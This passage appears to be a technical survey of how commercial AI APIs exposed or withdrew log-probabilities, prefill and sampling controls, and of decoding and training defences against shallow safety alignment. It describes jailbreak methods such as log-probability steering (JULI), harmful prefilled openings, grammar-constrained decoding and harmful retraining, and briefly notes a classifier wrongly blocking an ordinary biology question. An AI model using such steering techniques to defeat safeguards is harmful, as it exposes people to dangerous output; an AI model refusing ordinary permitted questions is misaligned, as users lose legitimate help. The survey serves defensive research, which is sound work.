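The surface on which a model's outputs lie can serve as its signature. Suppose in another four-token model the logit of "water" is always that of "tea" plus twice that of "coffee". Prompt A's logits of 2, 1, 3 and 1 can't have come from that model, because its "water" logit would have to be 4. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on versions of a small open model, Pythia, saved at different points in its training. An output from one version fitted only that version's surface, even when compared with the versions saved just before and after it. The check doesn't require knowing the prompt.

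A customer could use the signature to find out what kind of change a provider has made. If the logits for a fixed prompt change but the surface stays the same, the provider has probably altered its hidden instructions or retrained only part of the model. If the surface changes too, the provider has probably retrained the whole model. An auditor could also catch a company selling an open model against the terms of its licence, unless the company had retrained it slightly to avoid detection.

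This signature is easy to forge, because anyone who has mapped the surface can invent new points on it. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) propose a stronger one in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*. Real models scale the hidden vector to a fixed length before the final layer, a step the toy model leaves out. With two hidden numbers, the possible vectors would then form a circle, which the final layer would stretch into an ellipse. Finlayson and colleagues know of no way to produce new points on the ellipse without first working out its shape. The queries needed to do so would cost over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. By a rough extrapolation, the calculation for a model of that size would take thousands of years.

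They suggest that providers could give the details of their ellipses to a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful reply and the provider denied generating it, the third party could check. But the check needs the probabilities as well as the text, and the user would normally have only the text. The method is better suited to companies and auditors that record API responses systematically.

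Chauvin and colleagues show that detecting silent changes takes much less access than this. They sent the single letter "x" to 189 commercial endpoints every hour for over four months and recorded the top log-probabilities for the first token of the reply. Because these values vary slightly between identical requests, they used a statistical test to compare the averages from one day with those from the next. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of retraining. Hourly monitoring of one endpoint would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that use only the text.

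The test found 37 suspected changes, 34 to open-weight models hosted by various companies and none to OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a change. Of the four the researchers contacted, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. The test can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. But it works without logit bias, so OpenAI's March 2024 fix didn't affect it. A provider can therefore block measurement of its model's width and still let customers monitor the model for changes.

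### Twenty log-probabilities and numerical precision

*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, published by Zhang, Rando and colleagues in 2026, showed that log-probabilities from a single request, made without logit bias, reveal how finely a model rounds its logits. Providers round numbers more coarsely to save memory and computing time, but rarely say how coarsely.

The three drinks in the first section show why this works. Their log-probabilities of about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41 differ by whole numbers, which suggests that the logits sat on a grid with steps of 1. The same reasoning applies to real grids, which are much finer and have steps of varying size. There is almost no chance that 20 values would all fit a coarser grid by accident.

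Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 models used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a coarser 16-bit format. For each of the ten models tested, at least 97 of 100 prompts indicated the same precision, but the researchers could not confirm the results independently. In their blog post, *precision extraction*, they call the leak relatively minor and say that adding random noise to the log-probabilities would stop it. Customers could also use the method to detect whether a provider had quietly switched to coarser logits to save money, though it does not reveal rounding elsewhere in the model.

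### Trade secrets and dangerous content

Knowing that a model is 2,048 numbers wide doesn't help anyone get dangerous instructions from it. The leak harms the provider, because competitors learn something about the model's size and running costs, but the harm seems small. Finlayson and colleagues argue that knowing the width wouldn't help a competitor improve its own model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences from learning the final layer, though they thought it might help with other attacks.

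Using log-probabilities to draw out harmful replies, as *JULI* did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, puts people other than the provider at risk and calls for different defences. Measuring a model's width took up to 2 million queries even for ada, so a provider can protect that secret by making the data expensive to collect. *JULI* needed only the five most likely tokens at each step. OpenAI's fix still exposed those and apparently added 15 more, so it protected the company's secrets without reducing the risk of misuse. Adding just enough noise to hide a model's rounding would probably do little to prevent steering either, because it would hardly change which tokens are most likely.

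A filter on the finished text, by contrast, can block a harmful reply, but it doesn't hide the model's width, because harmless or meaningless replies reveal it just as well.

Withdrawing log-probabilities altogether, as providers later did for many models, guards against both harms but ends cheap monitoring by customers. A provider might instead return log-probabilities only for the first token of replies to a few fixed test prompts, which would leave an attacker almost nothing to steer. But Chauvin and colleagues point out that a provider could recognise monitoring requests and keep answering them the same way while changing the model for everyone else. For monitoring to be credible, auditors would need to choose their own prompts, so the provider would have to give at least some outsiders broader access.

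## Which controls commercial APIs offered and withdrew, 2023 to 2026

The largest American providers have mostly narrowed the access they offer and have given few reasons for it. In late 2023, OpenAI and Google customers could read log-probabilities and set logit biases. As late as January 2025, Anthropic was extending prefill, which lets customers write the opening of Claude's reply, to work when the model was using outside tools. By late 2026, OpenAI's strongest GPT-6 models and Google's Gemini 3 models returned no log-probabilities, and Anthropic's newest models did not support prefill.

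### OpenAI

OpenAI's chat models still offered both log-probabilities and logit bias after the 2024 leak, but customers could no longer combine them to measure a model. The controls changed more when reasoning models arrived.

In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, customers compared their tests of the GPT-5 models. The first GPT-5 models rejected requests for log-probabilities with the message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". GPT-5.1 returned some again if customers turned reasoning off, although one customer noted that OpenAI hadn't announced this as a new feature. In one set of tests, GPT-5.1 returned the five most likely tokens, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned one and failed with a server error when asked for two. GPT-5.4 later returned 20, but GPT-5.4-mini still failed. These failures look like faults rather than deliberate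 restrictions, because the error message was only a prompt to try again.

OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, made the link to reasoning an explicit rule. Customers who leave reasoning on must remove the log-probability, temperature and top-p settings from their requests. They can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model, or in GPT-6.1 Sol. Sol therefore lost log-probabilities in version 6.1.

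OpenAI gives no reason for the rule in the guide. It also does not list logit bias among the settings to remove, so customers have to test each model to find out whether logit bias still works.

### Google

Google officially introduced log-probabilities on Vertex AI, its cloud platform for developers, on 16 July 2025. Customers could request 1 to 20 alternatives to each token. Dong recommended log-probabilities for confidence scores and for autocomplete, which can suggest the most likely next tokens as someone types. Dong also used them to check answers based on retrieved documents. In a demonstration with invented documents, the model's answer had the highest average log-probability when the search had found the right passage.

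Google later reversed this for its newer models. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reported that previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had stopped returning log-probabilities from one day to the next. Another developer lost them on Gemini 2.5 as well, though evidently not permanently for everyone, since J_Kvt found in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. J_Kvt asked Google whether their absence from newer models was a bug or a decision. By August 2026, Google's staff had replied that it was "WAI", or working as intended, and that 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities. They gave no reason, and their reply leaves open whether Gemini 4 will return them.

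### Anthropic

Anthropic never offered logit bias. According to an article republished by the technology publisher O'Reilly, it never returned log-probabilities either. Its customers could steer with prefill, sampling settings and forced tool use, which makes the model call an outside program, such as a search engine, instead of answering in text.

Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) show when it withdrew prefill, sampling settings and forced tool use. Prefill was the first to end, with Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, though sampling settings had already narrowed in August 2025, when Opus 4.1 stopped accepting temperature and top-p in the same request. Opus 4.7, released on 16 April 2026, rejected any non-default sampling value, as did Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. Fable 5.1, launched on 1 September, rejected forced tool use, and Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 followed later that month.

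Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, did not restore prefill, forced tool use or the sampling settings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says that the first two return errors and tells customers to omit the sampling settings.

Anthropic offers substitutes, but they give developers less control. A developer who wants a table can no longer start the model's reply with the header row and has to ask for it in the instructions, which makes the row likely but not certain. Developers who used to force a tool call can instead name the tool in an instruction and attach a strict template for its input. The template controls the form of the call but doesn't guarantee that the model will make it.

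| Date | Provider | Change | Reason given in the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Google | Introduces log-probabilities on Vertex AI | To show developers how the model chooses words |
| 2025 | OpenAI | First GPT-5 models refuse log-probabilities | "Not supported with reasoning models" |
| 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.1 returns some with reasoning off | None |
| November 2025 | Anthropic | Launches output constraints | To guarantee the format of replies |
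| February 2026 | Anthropic | Refuses prefill from Opus 4.6 | None |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Refuses custom sampling settings from Opus 4.7 | None |
| By August 2026 | Google | 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities | None, beyond "working as intended" |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Refuses forced tool use from Fable 5.1 | None |
| 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 models return log-probabilities only with reasoning off | None |

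### The control that survived

Output constraints became more widely available over the same period. Anthropic took them out of testing in January 2026, and OpenAI supports them on its GPT-6 models. At each step, the decoder sets the probability of every token that the parser rules out to zero and scales up the rest:

new p(i) = p(i) / (sum of p(j) over all allowed tokens j)

In the drinks example, "tea", "coffee" and "water" had probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a café runs out of tea and its ordering software allows only the other two, their probabilities rise to 0.73 and 0.27. This has the same effect as an infinitely negative logit bias on "tea".

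A template for a whole order might require a drink from a list, followed by a number of cups. The parser first allows only the opening bracket, then only the name of the first field, the listed drinks, the name of the second field, and digits, in that order. The model chooses only the drink and the number of cups.

The constraint guarantees the form of an answer but not its truth. Suppose the customer never said how many cups, and the model gives "unknown" a probability of 0.80, "1" a probability of 0.15 and "2" a probability of 0.05. If the template requires a number, the probabilities become 0.75 for "1" and 0.25 for "2", and the café receives a guess as if it were the customer's order. A careful developer would add "unknown" to the permitted values. According to the O'Reilly article, forcing replies into JSON, the most common format for such templates, may also make a model perform worse.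 *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (Zhang, Lu and Li, 2026) reports that output constraints can weaken a model's refusals, and that further safety training can restore them.

Providers may have kept this control because so much business software depends on it. It also lets customers change the model's output without showing them its probabilities.

### Why the others went

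The clearest statement of a motive came from Sanders, an OpenAI employee, who wrote on a discussion forum that OpenAI disables prefill "for safety", even though customers love the control it gives them (*All of Ted Sanders's Comments + Replies*). He urged Anthropic to do the same, arguing that if some providers kept prefill, the others would be more likely to give in and offer it too. A reply from Anthropic's side said the company kept prefill partly because it believed its Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen for harmful text, could withstand it. Anthropic later removed prefill, possibly because it had lost confidence in that defence, though it may have had a different reason.

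Safety concerns could also explain why companies withdrew log-probabilities, since *JULI* needed only five per token to draw harmful replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro. But GPT-5.4 returned 20 per token with reasoning off, and Google kept the feature in Gemini 2.5 Flash. A company worried about misuse might still offer log-probabilities on weaker models, which can do less damage, so these exceptions neither confirm nor rule out a safety motive.

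Another possible motive is protection against copying. In distillation, a developer trains a cheap model to imitate an expensive one. If the expensive model completes "I would like a cup of" with "tea", the cheap model learns from that one word. If the API also returns log-probabilities, the cheap model can learn from the same example that "coffee" was about a third as likely as "tea". The O'Reilly article argues for more access but acknowledges that log-probabilities make copying faster.

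A wish to prevent copying can't easily explain why Anthropic removed the options to choose a temperature and force a tool call, because a copier learns little from either. Anthropic does try to prevent copying, and it blocks some requests to Fable 5 under terms that forbid customers to reverse-engineer the model or duplicate its outputs.

The design of reasoning models fits OpenAI's record best. Such a model may settle on an answer before it writes the first visible word. If it concludes in its reasoning that a restaurant review is neutral, it may give the label "Neutral" a probability near 100%, even if a second attempt would have produced "Positive". The log-probability would then measure how reliably the model repeats its conclusion, which is much less useful than a measure of confidence. Forced tool use raises a different problem. LiteLLM, a maker of software for connecting to many providers'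 models, explains that thinking is always on in Fable 5.1 and that a forced call would skip it.

That explanation also has exceptions. Fable 5 accepted forced tool use even though its thinking was always on too. Claude Opus 5 lets customers turn thinking off but has the same restrictions on prefill and sampling as the newer models. Google's Gemini 2.5 models reason before they answer and still returned log-probabilities, so reasoning doesn't prevent an API from providing them.

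Watermarking may be another reason Anthropic restricted custom sampling settings, though the company hasn't linked the two. Its watermark is a hidden pattern that marks text as written by AI. In November 2026 Anthropic warned that text from Sonnet 4.6 might not carry the watermark if a customer had changed the sampling settings, so a provider that wants to mark every reply has good reason to keep customers from changing them. But Anthropic announced the watermark for Opus 4.7 more than six months after that model had begun rejecting custom settings.

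More than one of these motives may have played a part, and the motives may differ between controls. OpenAI's ban on prefill is the only case where someone at the company has stated the motive, so any account of Anthropic's or Google's motives is a guess.

### Who still returned log-probabilities, and what auditors did with them

In December 2025 Chauvin and colleagues reported that 164 of the 710 working endpoints they tested on OpenRouter, or 23%, returned log-probabilities. OpenRouter passes requests on to more than 60 providers, and each endpoint is one model at one provider. They sent the letter "x" to all 813 listed endpoints, got a proper answer from 710, and then repeated the request, this time asking for log-probabilities. Fireworks and Azure returned five per token, xAI eight and the others 20. The 164 endpoints included all of xAI's available models, several of OpenAI's and many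 open-weight ones.

The survey counts what providers offer without weighting by usage, so an obscure endpoint counts as much as a popular one. It may also miss endpoints that return log-probabilities to direct customers but not through OpenRouter.

Chauvin and colleagues detected silent changes to a model by comparing its average log-probabilities from one day to the next. Single values vary too much for this, because a provider processes many customers' requests together, on different machines. Suppose "tea" averages −0.41 on one day and −0.61 on the next, while "coffee" goes from −1.41 to −1.21. Each has moved by 0.2, so the distance between the days is 0.2. They then pool the readings from both days, split them at random into two groups and measure the distance again, repeating this many times. If the random groups almost never differ by as much as 0.2, the model or something around it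 has probably changed.

The researchers compared three ways of detecting altered models, using 290 altered versions of five small open models. They scored each method on how well it separated altered models from unaltered ones, with 0.5 being no better than guessing and 1 being perfect. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, repeated algebra questions scored 0.878 and a comparison of written replies scored 0.670. The margins of error are too wide to show which of the first two is more accurate, so tracking's clear advantage over the algebra questions is that it costs much less. Tracking was less effective at detecting LoRA, a form of retraining that takes little compute and alters a model only slightly.

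The test for live services was much less sensitive than the laboratory test. To avoid false alarms, the researchers reported a change only if the average distance was far outside the endpoint's normal range and above 1, meaning that a typical token had become about 2.7 times more or less likely. They reported 37 changes, slightly less than one per endpoint per year, and may have missed many smaller ones.

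Monitoring can become more expensive even when a provider still returns log-probabilities. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring replies of at least 16 tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not through its own API. At the prices the researchers used, this would raise the yearly cost of hourly checks from 14 cents to about $1.70. Auditors could easily pay that, but they can't work around a complete withdrawal of log-probabilities as cheaply.

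### The case for more access

Auditors argue that people rely on models staying the same. A regulator may test a model once and assume that the provider keeps serving it, and a researcher can't reproduce a result if the model has changed. Chauvin and colleagues point to three incidents in 2025 in which users of xAI's Grok on X received a version with altered hidden instructions. xAI blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update. The researchers hope that customers will demand log-probabilities, especially for open-weight models. Secrecy is hardest to justify for these models because anyone can download them and compute the probabilities, yet they account for nearly all the suspected changes.

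Developers make a different argument, about reliability. The article in O'Reilly describes each restriction as a policy choice, not a technical necessity. With prefill, a developer can keep the good first half of an answer and have the model rewrite only the rest. With log-probabilities, a program can pass close calls to a person, which matters in medicine or law. Richer output constraints could, for example, limit a model to legal chess moves. People who run open models already have software for many such formats. The article proposes a separate, more advanced interface for developers who need these controls, and notes that OpenAI and Google each already run more than one.

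It also responds to the safety objection by arguing that many companies already use classifiers to screen prompts for attacks, and that the same classifiers could screen prefilled text. This is a reasonable answer for prefill, because the provider receives the whole opening before the model continues it. The answer is less complete for log-probabilities, because a customer can choose a word from the returned list that never appeared in the model's reply. A classifier would have to check both the text the customer sends back and the text the model writes.

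The article goes further and asks for at least the top 20 log-probabilities for every token, including those in the hidden reasoning. These would be very useful for finding out why an answer went wrong. They would also give someone trying to copy the model nearly everything they need, so providers are unlikely to offer them to all customers. The warning that developers may leave for open models is harder to dismiss. Those who switch get every control described here, and no provider can see how they use them.

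### Comparing the options

A provider can choose something between publishing every probability and withholding them all. The main options restrict different uses:

| Option | What it stops | What it leaves open | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return fewer log-probabilities | Reading the less likely tokens | Some steering, even with five per token | Weaker classification and auditing |
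| Round or add noise | Measuring exact values | Most steering, unless the rounding is coarse | Small for confidence scores, larger for research |
| Limit the rate of requests | Large-scale copying and measurement | Steering a few replies | Delays for heavy users |
| Run the steering for customers | Unsupervised use of the probabilities | Harmful signals that pass review | More computation, less privacy |
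| Classify the output | Harmful text, however someone produced it | Copying, and text the classifier misjudges | Wrongly blocked requests |
| Verify researchers | Anonymous use of the strongest controls | Misuse by approved people | Paperwork, and exclusion of outsiders |

Returning fewer log-probabilities helps prevent misuse only if the number is very low. Cutting the list from 20 to five makes it harder to sort text into many categories, but five would still have been enough for the attack in *JULI*. A provider could return only the chosen token's log-probability, which is enough for a simple confidence score and reveals nothing directly about the alternatives.

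The effect of rounding depends on whether the provider rounds log-probabilities or probabilities. Rounded to the nearest half, the log-probabilities of the three drinks become −0.5, −1.5 and −2.5, which preserves their order and the gaps between them. Rounding probabilities to whole percentages could hide more. Suppose a model gives a refusal a probability of 99.9%, and two harmful openings 0.06% and 0.04%. The customer would see 100, 0 and 0, and couldn't tell which harmful opening was likelier. A business that sorts restaurant reviews would hardly notice, but a safety evaluator looking for a one-in-100,000 token couldn't detect it. Whether rounding like this would stop real attacks needs testing. Random noise is a weaker defence if it changes with each request, because averaging 100 answers cuts the noise to a tenth.

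Rate limits work well against attacks that need a lot of data, such as measuring a model's width. But steering a 500-token reply one token at a time takes only about 500 requests, and a limit low enough to prevent that would also block ordinary customers. Limits work better if the provider knows who is behind the requests. In October 2026 Anthropic began letting companies that resell access identify each of their customers, so that Anthropic can restrict one offender without cutting off the whole company.

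Provider-run steering would let customers choose a goal while the provider runs the decoder. A company that wanted more formal emails could upload two small models, and the provider would add the difference between their logits to the large model's logits and return only the text. The provider could cap the steering weight and forbid negative ones. It would still have to check what the uploaded models do, because a pair tuned on harmful text would steer the output towards harm even with a positive weight. The company would have to share its models and perhaps pay for the extra computation. Output constraints already work this way, except that the customer supplies a template instead of small models.

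Output classifiers check the text itself, so they don't depend on how someone steered the model. Anthropic runs them on requests to Fable 5 and on its responses as it writes them. Opus 5.5 has one for cybersecurity and one for biology, according to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*. Classifiers also catch harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes how a journalist asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" soon after its release and was moved to a less capable model. Anthropic corrected that case within days, and it lets developers send declined requests to another model automatically. A classifier strict enough to catch most dangerous text will probably still block some ordinary biology.

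Verified access is meant to avoid this trade-off by giving different users different levels of access. Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program lets researchers request models that the company has retired for everyone else. Some of those models accepted prefill when they were on sale, so researchers may still be able to study some of the older controls. Anthropic also reserves Mythos 5.2 for organisations it has verified, for example for cybersecurity work.

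Verifying an account doesn't unlock the controls described here. Mythos 5.2 rejects prefill and forced tool use, as Fable 5.2 does. Providers could give auditors the data they need by offering log-probabilities only to verified accounts. But unless an independent body decided who qualified, auditors would need permission from the company they were checking.

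## Safety measures that act on token probabilities

Safety training is concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply, a weakness that Qi and colleagues call shallow alignment. This weakness makes prefill so powerful. A provider can withdraw prefill, as Anthropic did, but developers can also address the weakness itself by changing the decoder to favour safer tokens or by training the model to return to a refusal after a bad start.

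### Why safety depends on the first few tokens

To see where in a reply safety training has its effect, Qi and colleagues had a version of GPT-3.5 without working safeguards answer 330 harmful instructions. For each token in these answers, they gave an aligned model and its base model the instruction and the preceding part of the answer, then calculated the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions.

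If the base model opens with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Sorry" 10%, and alignment training swaps these figures, the divergence at the first position is 1.76. Twenty tokens later, the base model might give the next word of the harmful answer a probability of 0.9, and the aligned model 0.8. If there is only one alternative word, the divergence at that position is 0.04.

In both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* reports the same pattern for Llama 3.1, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 to about 0.5.

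A low divergence means that the aligned model continues a harmful answer much as its base model would. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the aligned Llama-2 produced harmful replies 42.1% of the time, and with 40 tokens it did so 57.0% of the time. Steering only the opening therefore produces most of the effect, and steering later tokens meets little resistance. A model can also pass an ordinary safety test just by learning to begin with a refusal. The Llama-2 base model's harmful-response rate fell from 68.6% to 16.4% when its replies had to begin with "I cannot", and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot".

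Qi and colleagues argue that the training data explains why models can fail to refuse once they have begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that could be penalised.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. Training on an example answer raises the log-probability of each token in it, and the push on a token's logit is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If a base model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.05, the push is 0.95. After "Sorry, I", the base model may already give "cannot" a probability of 0.95, so the push is only 0.05. Lyu and colleagues prove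 that the learning signal from later tokens shrinks towards zero as the base model becomes certain of them. In their measurements, though, the probabilities of later tokens settled nearer to 0.5 than to 1, which would leave about half of the maximum push. Their mechanism and the missing examples probably each explain part of the effect.

### Changing the decoder

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, noticed that when a jailbreak succeeds, words such as "Sorry" are usually still among the likeliest first tokens. Their decoder moves those words up. They first collect the model's own refusals of 36 harmful queries and retrain a copy of the model on them, which gives them a more cautious expert. Then, at each step, the decoder goes down both models' ranked lists until it has at least five tokens in common, and gives each of these a new score:

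new p = original p + a × (expert p − original p)

The method applies the expert rule from DExperts to probabilities instead of logits, with a steering weight a of 3, and then rescales the scores to add up to one. Suppose that under a jailbreak the original model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.8 and "Sorry" 0.1, while the expert gives them 0.6 and 0.3. The new scores are 0.2 and 0.7, or about 0.22 and 0.78 after rescaling. On a harmless question the two models mostly agree, so the probabilities change little.

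The decoder does this only for the first two tokens, which keeps it fast and limits excess caution. On Vicuna-7B, a model with weak safety training, six attacks succeeded 83% of the time on average without the defence and 4% with it. On Llama-2, the average fell from 10% to under 1%. On a test of general helpfulness, Vicuna's score fell from 6.70 to 6.63 out of 10 and Llama-2's from 6.38 to 6.07. Generation took 7% longer on Vicuna and 3% longer on Llama-2.

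The success rates probably make the defense look better than it is, because they count any reply containing a stock refusal phrase as safe, even if it goes on to comply. Xu and colleagues call such replies rare but report 31 among 250, or about one in eight. They also had GPT-4 rate how harmful the replies were, and those ratings fell too.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment-Enhanced Decoding*, do without a second model. Their decoder counts how many tokens it needs to reach a fixed total probability, as in nucleus sampling. Under a jailbreak the count tends to rise, because words of compliance and words of refusal compete. The decoder also asks the same model for a second set of logits, this time showing it only the reply so far, without the user's prompt. It then mixes the two sets:

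new logit = (1 − c) × usual logit + c × logit without the prompt

To calculate the share c, the method subtracts a fixed margin from the difference between the two counts, then applies a sigmoid function to get a number between 0 and 1. If the usual logits need 18 tokens, the others need 4 and the margin is 10, c is the sigmoid of 4, or 0.98, and the prompt has almost no effect on decoding. With counts of 3 and 2 and the same margin, c is about 0.0001 and the reply does not change.

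Liu and colleagues tested four attacks on five models and applied the method to the first 30 tokens. The average success rate fell from 63% to 16% on Vicuna and from 32% to 9% on Llama-2, but only from 33% to 24% on Gemma, where one attack still worked 66% of the time. Refusals of harmless questions rose by at most 2 percentage points, except on Guanaco-7B, where they rose from 2% to 8% on one set of questions. Generation took 4% longer. The judge was again a list of phrases, and this one was loose enough to include "As a" and "it must", which could easily appear in a harmful reply. The method also seems badly suited to prefill, because it works by removing the prompt, and with prefill the harmful text is in the reply.

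The contrastive method in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) acts on every token, so it can still help after a harmful opening. The decoder runs the aligned model and its base model side by side. Wherever the base model gives a token a higher probability than the aligned model does, the decoder lowers that token's logit:

new logit = aligned logit − a × (base logit − aligned logit)

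All other tokens keep their logits. Suppose a reply has started badly and the aligned model gives "Then" a logit of 3 and "However" 2, while the base model gives them 5 and 1. With a weight of 1, "Then" drops to 1 and "However" stays at 2, so its probability rises from 0.27 to 0.73. For penalised tokens, the method is equivalent to DeRa with a weight above 1.

On Llama-3.1-8B, attacks that supply a short harmful opening succeeded 47.5% of the time with normal decoding and 0.2% with the penalty. Most of the nine benchmark scores moved by a point or less, though accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark on hateful text, fell from 53.3% to 48.6%. The divergence from the base model rose to about 10 at the start of a reply. Needless refusals are the side effect one would most expect from so strong a push, but none of the benchmarks measures them. The decoder must also run a second model of the same size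 for every token, which roughly doubles the computation. The researchers consider this a barrier to deployment.

All three methods have settings that someone must choose. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) criticises earlier decoding defences for often needing manual tuning and behaving inconsistently on borderline prompts. It proposes a simpler intervention in which the decoder produces one learned token that triggers the model's existing refusal behaviour.

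### Training that reaches later tokens

Qi and colleagues' own remedy is to train the model on the missing examples. Each has a harmful instruction, the opening of a harmful answer, and then an abrupt refusal. The harmful opening is left out half the time and otherwise has a random length of up to 100 tokens. They retrained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 such examples, and mixed in ordinary instructions with the model's own earlier answers to preserve its normal behaviour. The mathematics above suggests that this works because a refusal is very unlikely after a harmful opening, so 1 − p is close to 1 and the model learns a great deal from the example.

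When the model was given 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the harmful-response rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The success rate of an attack that uses optimised prompts also fell, from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another. The win rate on general instructions dropped from 51.8% to 49.5%, and scores in mathematics and programming stayed almost the same. Because the safety measure changes the model's weights, it doesn't slow generation.

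Later work tries to get the same depth in other ways. One approach builds the contrastive method's penalty into training. The model learns to imitate a teacher whose logits are 1.2 times the aligned model's minus 0.2 times the base model's, and it is penalised for high logits on the 100 tokens that the base model favours most over the aligned one. On Llama-2, this worked about as well as Qi and colleagues' examples, with 0.5% against 0.8%.

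In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) order the training data from easy to hard. A pair of safe and unsafe replies counts as easy if the model's own reply before training is more like the safe one. The researchers train the model in three stages, measuring progress in each against the model produced by the previous stage. They first had to clean the data. In one popular dataset, 82.2% of the replies labelled as preferable were unsafe.

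After training with the curriculum, the harmful-response rate averaged 9.9% across three models and three sets of harmful requests unlike the training data, compared with 23.5% after standard training on the same pairs. General test scores changed by about 3 percentage points at most, and needless refusals stayed near zero. The effect also reached later tokens. Between positions 20 and 100 of an unsafe reply, standard training lowered the log-probability of each token by 3.3 on average, which made a typical token about 27 times less likely. The curriculum lowered it by 9.0, which made a typical token about 8,000 times less likely.

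*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tests a method aimed at attacks through prompts and finds that it also helps against supplied openings. The table gives the success rates of such attacks, in percent:

| Training method | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery examples | Llama-2-7B | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Penalty on base-favoured tokens | Llama-2-7B | 23.0 | 0.5 |
| Penalty on base-favoured tokens | Llama-3.1-8B | 90.1 | 14.8 |
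| Penalty on base-favoured tokens | Qwen-2.5-7B | 85.9 | 44.3 |
| Penalty on base-favoured tokens | Qwen-3-8B | 96.1 | 16.4 |
| Easy-to-hard curriculum | Llama-3-8B | 41.6 | 29.1 |
| Easy-to-hard curriculum | Qwen-3-8B | 60.0 | 23.5 |
| Easy-to-hard curriculum | Yi-1.5-9B | 34.2 | 15.3 |
| Fail-closed alignment | Average of five models | 49.6 | 21.7 |

For the curriculum, the "before" figure was measured after standard training. The studies used different openings and judges, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods. The results depend heavily on the model. The fail-closed figure is an average over five models. Three were at 5.5% or below, so the other two must have averaged at least 46%.

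Deeper training also protects only to a limited depth. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, gave much longer harmful openings to a Gemma-2-9B model trained with Qi and colleagues' method. After 500 tokens it still refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests, while the ordinary version refused at most 1.3%. This large gain came without extra needless refusals (12.8%, compared with 14.0%), but about half of the attacks still worked. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than a quarter of the time after 100 tokens. Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful passage in the middle of a refusal can also turn the rest of the reply harmful, even when the refusal before it is long. They propose training on the worst of several such interruptions, wherever in the reply it falls.

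Zhang and colleagues check for harmful replies during decoding. About every 100 tokens, their program copies the conversation, inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn, and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the program returns it and stops. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the original reply. The marker works because safety training has taught the model to either refuse or comply at that point, and by then the conversation contains a stretch of harmful text that can trigger a refusal. With this check, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time even after 500 tokens. A faster version generates no extra text and applies a simple classifier to the model's internal activations at the marker. It stopped nearly all harmful replies on open models at depths of up to 2,500 tokens.

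### When outsiders have the weights

A decoding defence protects people only while the developer or an honest host runs the decoder, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave the defence out. This is also true of reward-guided methods such as LARA. Publishing a safer decoder along with a model is still worthwhile, because a company that runs an open model for its customers usually wants the protection.

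Even a provider that runs the whole system has to fit the defence to its API. *SafeDecoding* protects only the first two tokens of a response, which is of little use if customers can write a longer opening themselves. If the API returns log-probabilities from before the correction, a customer who can choose each token can use them to generate text as if the defence weren't there.

The effects of deeper training remain in the weights, so it still works against someone who downloads the model and only supplies a harmful opening or changes the sampling settings. It is much less effective against reversed steering because the base model stays the same. It might even strengthen the reversal by widening the gap between the base and trained models at later tokens.

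Retraining is harder to defend against. In Qi and colleagues' tests, a few steps of retraining on harmful examples raised the aligned Llama-2's harmful-response rate from 1.5% to 87.9%, and again changed the first tokens the most. Their deeper version held up slightly better when the new data was harmless, but it was still vulnerable to harmful data. They also designed a retraining objective that keeps the first five tokens' probabilities close to the original. In a full test with harmful examples, the harmful-response rate was 88.9% after ordinary retraining and 4.6% after constrained retraining. The constraint reduced Llama-2's gain from retraining on school mathematics (37.4% correct instead of 41.7%) but did not reduce Gemma's. It is a good safeguard for a company that retrains models on customers' data, but a person with the weights can use the ordinary objective instead.

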